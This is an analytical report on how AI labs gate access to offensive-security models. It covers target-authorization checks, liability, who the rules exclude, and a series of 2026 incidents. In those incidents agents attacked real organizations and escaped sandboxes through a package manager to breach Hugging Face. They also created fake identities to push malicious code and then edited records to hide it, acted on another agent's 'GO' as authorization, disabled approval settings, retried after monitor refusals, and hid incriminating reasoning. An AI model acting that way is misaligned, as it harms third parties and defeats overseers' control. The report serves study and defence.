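A simpler proposal, *HDP* (2026), is a signed record of what a person has authorized an AI agent to do. The record expires after 24 hours by default, and the software that uses it has to do the enforcing.

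A valid signature shows who signed a grant, but not whether the signer had the right to authorize attacks on every address it lists. The bus company's director could sign a grant for all 40 addresses, and the software would then permit attacks on the three that the company had no right to include. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, but even a model that always did so would attack those three if the scope included them.

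#### Escrow with an accredited body

An accredited body such as CREST could hold the client's contract and target list, and tell the lab only whether a particular address was on the list. No such service appears to exist. The nearest published idea is in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI hacking capabilities than attackers. It suggests that an independent body could accredit security experts on a lab's behalf, partly because the lab may compete with some applicants. A body that held target lists would have to vet each job as well as each person.

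This approach could catch all three of the bus company's mistakes, because the body's staff could look up who owned each address and ask for the hosting provider's consent. It would also be the slowest and most expensive approach. Criminals would badly want the body's list of which organizations were being tested, when and where. If the staff filed the papers without looking up the addresses, the lab would be no better off than with a scanned letter.

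| Check | Does it exist? | Main cost | Which of addresses 38 to 40 it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of control | Yes, in products that run tests themselves | The client's time, and up to a day for a manual check | Probably only 40 |
| Published bounty scope | The lists exist, but no lab describes checking them | Keeping the lists current | None, since the bus company has no program |
| Signed grant | In prototypes | Giving every client a signing key | None |
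| Escrow | No, only as an idea | Staff, fees, delay and a valuable store of secrets | All three, if staff look up the owners |

A lab could avoid much of the problem by running the tests itself. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that, for the most dangerous systems, the developer or a government attack defenders' networks for them and give nobody else direct access. Whoever ran the tests would deal with the client directly and could ask for the address list, as any testing firm does. But they would still have to find out about the hosting provider, and clients would have to let a powerful AI company or a government into sensitive systems.

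### Targets without a single owner

Checking who owns the target works poorly for some of the most useful security research. Anyone may copy an open-source program and attack it on her own laptop without permission, so she would pass a consent check. But the exploit she writes could work against everyone who uses the program, so the lab has more reason to ask what she will do with it than who owns the target.

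*Asymmetry by Design* proposes vetting people instead. Filters would block exploit writing for most users. Trusted researchers, potentially tens of thousands of them, would verify their identity each time they used the advanced features and accept closer logging. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, including by patching flaws, so the lab can direct some of this work toward repairs.

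A device that a researcher has bought is a more complicated case. Suppose she is testing her own home security camera. She could show the lab a receipt, and she is allowed to attack that camera. But any flaw she finds may also exist in cameras in thousands of other homes, and the receipt doesn't authorize her to attack those cameras or the maker's online service that stores the video.

Analysts study malicious software without permission from the criminals who wrote it, and both labs include this work in their lower tiers. Consent starts to matter when an analyst wants to break into the server that the software reports to. Criminals often run such servers on machines they have hacked, so the owner may be another victim.

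In all three cases, a researcher's record of reported flaws probably tells a lab more than any document about the target.

### Delay and secrecy

Defenders can reasonably object that checking every target would slow them down. A ten-day test can't easily accommodate a day's wait each time the client adds a server, and a large testing firm may run many tests at once. Speed matters even more when an attacker is already inside a hospital's network, because responders can't wait for a verification file to appear on a web server that may no longer work.

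Keeping target lists secret is an equally serious problem. A thief who stole a list of targets and test dates would learn where a company expects to find weaknesses and when its staff may mistake a real attack for a test. *Asymmetry by Design* includes details of security systems, confidential business information and personal data among the information that defenders want to protect. It also warns that competing AI companies may win customers by monitoring them less, so if only one lab demanded target lists, it could lose business to a less careful rival.

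Cryptography could reduce some of the exposure. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype intended to prove that a particular request from an AI agent complies with a policy. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A testing firm might eventually use this method to prove that address 12 was on its client's list without showing the lab the other 39. But the lab would still see address 12 if its model carried out the attack, and the proof would not correct any mistakes in the list.

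Full checks are more practical if labs reserve them for the highest tier. Applicants for Specialized Access already face a long review, so asking them to confirm who owns each target and when each test will run would add little delay to work that probably takes months to plan. A mistake in a test of a power grid could also cut off electricity to people who never agreed to the test. *Asymmetry by Design* similarly suggests that developers could grant access only until a specific job is done.

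Under that rule, the bus company's test would go unchecked because it belongs in the Red Team tier. A lab could still have its software look up each public address in the registry and warn the tester when the registered owner wasn't her client. To avoid constant false alarms, the lab could skip the warning for cloud providers such as AWS that already let customers test their own resources. The lookup would take seconds and use only an address the lab already had. A dishonest tester would ignore the warning, but an honest one who saw the hosting provider's name beside address 39 would probably call the provider before continuing.

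## Do AI agents stay within the scope their users were given?

Security testing contracts rely on testers to read the limits, ask when they are unclear, and answer for crossing them. A tester who breaks into the wrong company can lose her job and certifications, and perhaps go to prison. Testers also understand unwritten limits, such as that a client's silence about another company's website isn't permission to attack it.

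The labs vet the human tester, but an AI agent may do most of the attacking, and it has no job or certificate to lose. Its behavior depends on the tester's instructions and its training, and it can try thousands of targets while the tester sleeps. In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during security exercises. In tests, newer models have gone outside their scope much less often, but they still do it sometimes.

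### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for the labs, runs capture-the-flag exercises in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake left a connection open. In one exercise, the made-up company's name matched a real web domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, found credentials there and used them to operate the site, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August.

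Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three similar incidents, all involving Irregular's environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how each model behaved as signs emerged that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognized that the company was real, and it carried on.
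- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model's reasoning had noted that this would be an attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the machine sat in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

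The last model was also the newest, which fits the idea that better models notice real targets and stop. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, and considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgment is fair for the early part of each run, because the models were working from false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

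A penetration test can go wrong in the same way. If the bus company's list includes the server it shares with the dentist, the tester passes that mistake on to her agent. The dentist then depends on the agent to notice unfamiliar files and stop.

### Instructions that left something out

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and most of them came from one agent's sustained effort. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

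That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public view. It also opened a server holding exploit code to the internet, although the setup didn't work.

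AISI's instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the published prompt and argued that the models had found "loopholes in the rules" without breaking any (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). AISI regards the actions as unsanctioned because it meant to authorize attacks only on the simulated networks.

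Schneier may be right about the wording, but a professional tester would side with AISI and treat a system that nobody mentioned as off limits. The agents acted as if such systems were in scope. OpenAI has similarly found that its coding agents sometimes treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. Rules of engagement written for people may therefore be too short for an agent, because they leave out what any tester would already know.

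In a number of runs, another cause besides the wording was a mistake in the prompt that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. But in some runs the agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents faced a technical barrier as well as instructions, and they got through it. In July, the company was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of very hard exploit-writing tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted.

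According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and made it send internet requests on their behalf. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used it to leave notes for one another. The agents then used exposed credentials and new exploits to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to their tasks. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

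Part of OpenAI's explanation is that the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A human tester who can't get in reports this and still gets paid, but ExploitGym gave credit only for the flag, so an agent with an impossible task had no acceptable way to finish.

One agent noted in its reasoning that its task didn't cover attacking Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and went ahead. The marketing manager had no authority over the hospital's servers but did work for the hospital, whereas this go-ahead came only from another agent. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

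Some commentators asked whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the labs' products, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely for the Hugging Face break-in, because the company reported it four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all note that these tests ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic believes its public safeguards would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. This should reassure ordinary users more than the clients of penetration testers, because access tiers exist to loosen some of those safeguards. An approved tester's agent runs with fewer safeguards than the public product but more than the agents in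 the summer's tests.

### Training agents to respect scope

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether its models would do something similar again. The test uses the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second flag planted in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment, such as an internal software registry with a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator. A model passes if it leaves that infrastructure alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

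OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted services 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, never attacked them, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI didn't build training exercises to match this test, so the result is better evidence that Astra learned something general about staying within limits. But the test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero here doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

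In the same kind of test, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). With OpenAI's deployment safety instructions added, the rate fell to zero. However, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that the model's training had included a simulated evaluation meant to mimic the Hugging Face incident, according to CyberScoop. A model trained on something close to the test should do well on it, so the score is weaker evidence that it would stay in scope on an unfamiliar client's network.

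AISI ran the most useful outside test, and Astra did worse on it. The test simulated a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models stood in for the network, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to get the code accepted, much as Mythos 5 had done in July. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond the scope in 2 of 500 runs.

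One extra line about what was off limits prevented nearly all of the violations, so a tester should copy the exclude list into the agent's instructions and add that anything not listed as in scope is also forbidden. But a rate of 2 in 500 would still mean about four violations in a thousand sessions. Ordinary engagements are probably easier than AISI's exercise, so the real rate may be lower, but nobody has published a rate for them.

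Astra mentioned scope in its reasoning in every run of a sample that AISI chose because those runs were more likely to go wrong, so its failures didn't come from overlooking the limits. AISI also found that Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A human tester would struggle to justify attacking a client's systems after receiving only an out-of-office reply.

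In any of these tests, an agent may have exceeded its scope because it believed the environment was simulated. Astra often reasoned that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified its flaws. If Astra exceeds its scope only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 12% figure overstates the danger. However, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. AISI is running further experiments on this question.

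Evidence from everyday work suggests that agents rarely exceed their scope, but sometimes still do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and flagged 34 responses for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, an employee had asked it to add fake users to a test workspace. When it was denied access through the normal route, it bypassed the application's controls and tried to write the users directly into the database.

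There is less public evidence about Claude. OpenAI published how often Astra stayed within scope, while Anthropic's account of its three incidents suggests improvement but gives no such rates.

### Turning the limits into software

If an agent sometimes ignores a written limit, the tester can enforce the limit in a way the agent can't ignore. The controls that the labs and AISI adopted or strengthened after the summer resemble parts of the rules of engagement.

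| Control | What it does | Closest part of the rules of engagement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Tells the agent what it may attack | The address list and exclude list | The agent may ignore it |
| Permission settings | Fix which actions the agent may take without approval | The permitted methods | An agent with enough access can change the settings |
| Action review | Has a second model judge certain commands before they run | Asking the client before a risky step | The agent may retry or look for a way around |
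| Outbound network limits | Let traffic reach only approved addresses | The address list | The agent may send traffic through an approved machine |
| Isolation | Keeps the agent's computer apart from other systems | The place the testers work from | A single flaw can open it |
| Live monitoring | Alerts people, who can stop the agent | Emergency contacts and stop conditions | People may react too slowly |

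Permission settings help only if the agent can't alter them. In one of the flagged coding tasks, an employee asked Astra to set up an automated helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected services and turned off the approval required for each action.

In action review, another decision-maker checks an agent's actions before they reach the target. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review that uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox. In a test that began just after Auto-review had refused a request, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again. Astra never tried to. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the Hugging Face break-in and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

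Network limits are the closest software equivalent to a list of targets. Suppose the bus company's tester has removed the hosting provider's three addresses from her list and set a firewall so that her agent can reach only the other 37. If the agent tries to reach one of those three, the firewall blocks it, even if the agent has concluded that the address is in scope. This makes the firewall a much stronger limit than a signed page. GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved networks limits where requests to the model come from but doesn't restrict what the agent attacks.

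Even a correctly configured firewall can't block every out-of-scope attack in a penetration test. Once the agent takes over the machine at address 12, it can attack from there without its traffic passing through the tester's firewall. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory in much this way. If the provider let the tester attack the bus company's site on the shared server, the tester would have to open address 39, and a filter that works by address couldn't then separate the bus company's pages from the dentist's.

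A tester can't use the strictest isolation because her agent has to reach real machines. AISI can isolate its agents more strictly because its targets are simulated. It is building finer network controls into its exercises and now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic's Red Team applicants only attest to their outbound network controls. A lab that wants more assurance could ask to see the firewall rules, since a reviewer would learn far more about a firm's habits from them than from a certificate.

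Monitoring can catch what the other controls miss if it runs while the agents are acting. AISI's staff stopped their tests within about an hour of an alert on July 28, but the unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25, and the alert came from general network security. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its responders must now pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A 30-minute response would still have been too slow for the agent that accepted a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases.

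Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less reliable way to monitor it. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include incriminating details. A testing firm should therefore keep its own record of the commands its agents run.

### Who answers when an agent strays

Suppose the tester tells her agent in writing to attack only the 37 addresses but doesn't set up a firewall to enforce the limit. The agent attacks the shared server anyway and copies the dentist's patient files. A human employee who did this could face charges, and the firm could dismiss them.

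There may be nobody to punish under criminal law, because the CFAA requires intent and section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires knowledge. If a court followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case and treated the tester as the one who accessed the server, it would still have to decide whether she did so intentionally when she had told the agent to stay away. Her position would be much worse if she had watched it open the dentist's files and let it continue.

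The contract with the lab mostly protects the lab. If the dentist sued OpenAI, OpenAI could invoke the indemnity in its August addendum and argue that the agent's attack was unauthorized use by the testing firm. The firm could answer that the model was at fault, because the firm's instructions were clear and the model was sold as trained to follow instructions.

The dentist's most practical option is probably to sue the testing firm for negligence, and the summer's incidents would help the case. Before July 2026, a firm might have persuaded a judge that nobody could expect an agent to go outside its scope like this. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all described how it happens and which controls limit it. A firm would now struggle to justify running an agent overnight with no firewall or human monitoring. The lab might share the blame if it knew, but didn't warn its customers,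 that the model often went outside its scope.

The Hugging Face case has fewer parties because OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it had no customer to pass the cost to. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the case, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

A testing firm and its client can add a clause to their services agreement, next to the one on crashed servers, specifying who pays if an agent goes out of scope. They could also make the firewall a contract term, so that leaving it out would be a breach, but the dentist could still sue in either case.

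## Whom do the access rules shut out, and at what cost?

Many honest testers can't get a lab's approval to run a hacking agent. Requiring a passport, certificates and company documents keeps out some criminals, but it also keeps out people who do lawful work without those documents. They are limited to what the standard or lower-tier models will answer.

### What the lower tiers refuse

OpenAI quantified part of that loss in August 2026 by measuring how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login, linking several exploits, or turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's.

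| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No approval | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 200 such requests, a tester with Blue approval would get one more answer than a tester with no approval. In one example that OpenAI published with the figures, only GPT-5.6 Cyber complied with a request for a Mac program that gets around the prompts protecting Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A thief could use those cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password, and a red team might want the same program to imitate such a theft.

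The test measures how often a model responds, not whether the answer works. The ranking changed when OpenAI tested skill. Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber at finding flaws in a body of code and reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol under Blue also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws in open-source software. So a tester without Red approval doesn't necessarily get a less skilled model, but the model refuses many of her requests.

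Sol under Blue also can't be refusing 98% of all exploit work, since it wrote exploits on ExploitBench. The difference may arise because the benchmark sets a clear laboratory task, while a bare request for a cookie-stealing program doesn't specify whose cookies the user wants. OpenAI chose the requests itself, and its announcement didn't include how many there were or how closely they match a tester's usual work. OpenAI also gave no comparable figure for defensive work, where Blue approval should help most. The 95% figure applies equally to a dishonest customer who gets into Red.

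An outside test found much the same barrier. In *Pentest Tests*, raesene gave several models six penetration-testing scenarios. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on all six, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all six after at most a few words. Neither model ran any commands. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

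The filters also catch people who aren't testing security. Sebastian van de Meer, who has run a German technology blog since 2003, was using Anthropic's coding tool in September for a task with no offensive purpose when a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-answer and the older Opus 4.8 took over. He had run into the same block several times while tracking down a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. Van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can set them off.

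The working time that approval saves is harder to estimate. Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the testing firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day on jobs that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI published his statement to promote the model, so it probably describes one of the better cases.

### People without an organization

Van de Meer applied to Anthropic's program the same day. The reviewers approved him after he showed a photo ID, answered questions about his work, and pointed them to his blog and public profiles. A defensive researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon, and described the program as a front door for people who work "under their own name." Companies have also got in quickly. Escape, which sells security testing, joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs within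 a month.

These accounts come from two researchers who succeeded, and both had a public record that a stranger could check in a few minutes. Anthropic expected to turn away some eligible applicants by mistake, according to an older version of its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

Individuals have since lost some access. On September 2, 2026, Anthropic told an applicant in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, that it would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Van de Meer's application listed the same three uses. Five weeks after that email, Anthropic introduced its tiers and limited individuals to the lowest, Defense Access. That tier covers checking whether a flaw is real, but penetration tests and exploit development now require Red Team Access, which only organizations can join.

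In return, Defense Access offers individuals the stronger Mythos models, and Anthropic names bounty hunters among the people the tier is for. But a bounty hunter often has to prove a flaw by exploiting it. It isn't obvious where checking a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins, so she will probably learn that she has crossed the line when the model stops answering.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction by closing Red to most individuals. Riley reported that month that OpenAI was extending early GPT-6 Astra access to individual researchers through Blue. At the end of the month, though, OpenAI's published rules still applied Astra's standard safeguards to anyone with only Blue approval.

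Suppose Dana leaves the Singapore firm to work for herself. She has the same skills and OSCP, but Anthropic would now treat her as an individual and offer her Defense Access. She could register a company and apply as a small testing firm, but that route requires a year in business and two certified testers. A recent CVE credit in the firm's own name would exempt it from both requirements, but any flaw she reported earlier would be credited to her or her old employer.

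#### Pseudonyms

Many researchers work under a pseudonym, sometimes to keep the work from an employer or because a company they reported has threatened them. A pseudonymous bounty hunter with years of accepted reports may have the best evidence of good conduct that any individual can offer. To use it, she has to give Anthropic a government ID and show that the profile belongs to the person named on it.

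Some researchers will accept identifying themselves to the lab, since only the lab learns who they are. A researcher who fears her own government may not, because the lab could be forced to hand over her identity. A bounty platform that already knows her legal name could vouch for her record without passing the name on, but neither lab's published rules include that option.

#### Students

The student who found the parcel company's flaw could apply to Anthropic as an individual if she has a paid plan. On Pro, the cheapest plan in the program, she would have to buy usage credits to use Mythos. OpenAI would also require a hardware key and proof that she is at least 18, so a talented 16-year-old could not qualify.

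A university can apply to Anthropic as an organization, which should get its security staff into Defense Access. But a professor whose group studies how exploits work and publishes the results doesn't clearly match any of the four kinds of applicant Anthropic describes for Red Team Access.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), published when Anthropic first restricted Mythos, called for independent audits and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. It argued that a company's internal judgment shouldn't be the only control over a tool this powerful. OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits. The credits help with the price, but a student whom the lab won't approve still can't get access.

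#### Testers far from the accreditors

The three testing accreditations Anthropic names all began in Britain or the United States, though CREST now has members in many countries. Anthropic introduces them with "such as," so a reviewer could accept others. A firm in a country with no accreditor can also use a CVE credit or FIRST membership, or take the small-firm route, which is open anywhere.

The small-firm route is still harder to afford in some places than in others. An exam fee that is minor for a London company may be several weeks' pay for a tester elsewhere, and the firm needs two people to pass. Its clients may also be small businesses that never signed a statement of work. Honest firms in poorer countries will probably qualify less often than equally honest firms in rich ones, although neither lab publishes approvals by country.

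#### Buying the result instead

Organizations that can't get access can hire someone who has it. OpenAI lets partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, build its cyber models into their products and services. For a hospital group with no security team, this is probably better than direct access, since it gets finished work from people who know how to use the model. The arrangement does little for an independent tester like Dana. The hospital used to hire people like her, and her larger competitors now have a tool that she doesn't.

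### Passports, client secrets and training data

Even people who are approved give up some privacy. An individual who joins Anthropic's program must give the company her photo ID, perhaps with a selfie, and let it store her conversations. Some organizations are exempt from data retention, but a researcher working alone has no organization through which to get that exemption.

Stored conversations help a lab look for misuse, but they are also unusually sensitive. A tester's session may contain a client's source code, working passwords, or details of an unfixed flaw. Her contract probably forbids her to share any of this, so she may need the client's agreement before she pastes it into a model. A thief who broke into the lab's archive could read about unfixed flaws at many companies.

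These worries culminated in a dispute over Daybreak Blue. Individual Blue users must turn on Advanced Account Security, which also switches off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations. In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed Blue users that from November 29 it would use their sessions "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off." *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the change covered only personal accounts, not business and enterprise customers.

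Researchers objected on LinkedIn and X. Some had confidentiality agreements with clients and couldn't let unpublished flaws into a training set. CyberScoop reported that others feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with their businesses. Mathematicians were already asking whether their sessions with OpenAI's models had helped the company solve the problems they were working on.

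OpenAI sent a second email promising personal users a way to opt out. Its safety lead, Fouad Matin, told CyberScoop that the company would use the data to prevent abuse of its models, not to train on defenders' work. He said the message was meant to make clear that OpenAI could, for safety purposes, use sessions from a program with "often higher-risk activity."

Matin's explanation is plausible, because a lab that offers looser filters needs examples of how people misuse them. But it describes a narrower use than OpenAI's first email, which said the data would be used "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse." The word "including" does leave room for other uses. Cornelißen's objection to the remedy is also fair, because OpenAI's login rule had protected these sessions automatically, and after the change a user would have to find a setting and switch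 it on.

Cornelißen advises people who use Daybreak for work to move to a business account and to specify in their contracts which accounts and tools may handle a client's data. That is good advice for a firm, but a bounty hunter without a company would have to rely on the opt-out.

### The case that gating disarms defenders

Many security professionals think the access rules achieve very little. In June 2026, after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, security leaders wrote a letter calling this a "unilateral disarmament" of Western defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They said they already used other models for audits and red teaming every day, and they named GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as having comparable abilities. They put Chinese open-weight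 models only months behind the best American ones. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run it on their own hardware, so a lab has no account to check or close.

The letter was about a government ban, but Saxe applies similar reasoning to the labs' own filters in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He argues that guardrails and passing security questions to weaker models make it harder for startups and independent researchers to invent things that help defenders.

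The best evidence for this side comes from Aisle, a security company that gave small open-weight models the code in which Mythos had found some of its best-known flaws. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* reports that all eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Another model identified the core of a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

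Aisle had already chosen the relevant code, however, and finding a flaw there is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, drew a similar distinction between Anthropic's withdrawn models when he defended them in June. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

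The open models in raesene's scenarios had similarly mixed results. A Qwen model from Alibaba, running on a local computer, did work that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 refused, and issued 81 commands in one scenario. In another, the test software recorded a success although the model had run no commands and had only read a file that contained the answer. An attacker with this model has an assistant that doesn't refuse but isn't very reliable.

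### The case that delay is worth the cost

Supporters of gating present it as a temporary advantage for defenders. OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers run similar ones at scale. It explained in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, with wider defensive access to follow. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, gives a practical reason for this order: if anyone could use a model that writes working exploits, misuse would spread faster than software maintainers can review code. Anthropic's filters interrupted Van de Meer for no good reason, but he still thinks they are right and says he would have worried more if there were none.

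A few months can make a large difference to what attackers could do. The company Irregular tests models on attacks against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on medium tasks from 15% to 30%. Sol was still OpenAI's current general model a month before Astra's release.

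Defenders have also used the time to find and fix flaws. In early work on Firefox, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos helped it find. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the 81. OpenAI also developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and reported them.

### How far behind the open models are

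None of these tests put an open-weight model through the same full attacks as Astra or Mythos, so they can't show how many months separate open models from those two. Aisle tested open models on selected code, and Irregular compared Astra with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The June letter's estimate that the gap is a matter of months came from people arguing against a ban, and both American and Chinese labs have released stronger models since.

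A lab that releases its weights can still try to make the model less useful to attackers. Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This probably has a limited effect, because much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and following long plans, which a lab can't remove without ruining the product.

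Anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing material back in, and Moonshot can't recall the model, just as Fortra couldn't recall a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike.

Criminals' choices suggest that hosted models are more useful to them than free, downloadable ones. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used Claude, and one group stole a company's AI key to do so, which it would have had little reason to do if a free model had worked as well. But the report covers only people Anthropic caught on its own service, so it would not include anyone who had switched to an open model.

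The argument for gating is much stronger for exploit chains against well-defended systems than for routine network tests. Refusing to run a routine test sets an honest tester back an afternoon but barely slows a thief with a local Qwen model. For the exploit chains, the best models seem to have a clear lead, and a thief probably can't yet download a substitute. It would therefore make sense for labs to loosen the rules on an ability once a downloadable model has it. OpenAI does something like this inside its highest tier, Red. Riley reports that it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer when it introduced the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a select few. It has not done the same for people outside Red.

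O'Shei mainly worries about who gets to use the head start. Large companies can afford the compliance work that vetted access requires, but their products depend on open-source code that volunteers maintain in their spare time. Anthropic does admit such maintainers to Defense Access as individuals. A volunteer who gets in can find the flaws in her project faster, but she still has to write and test patches and persuade thousands of users to install them before a model like Mythos is free to download.
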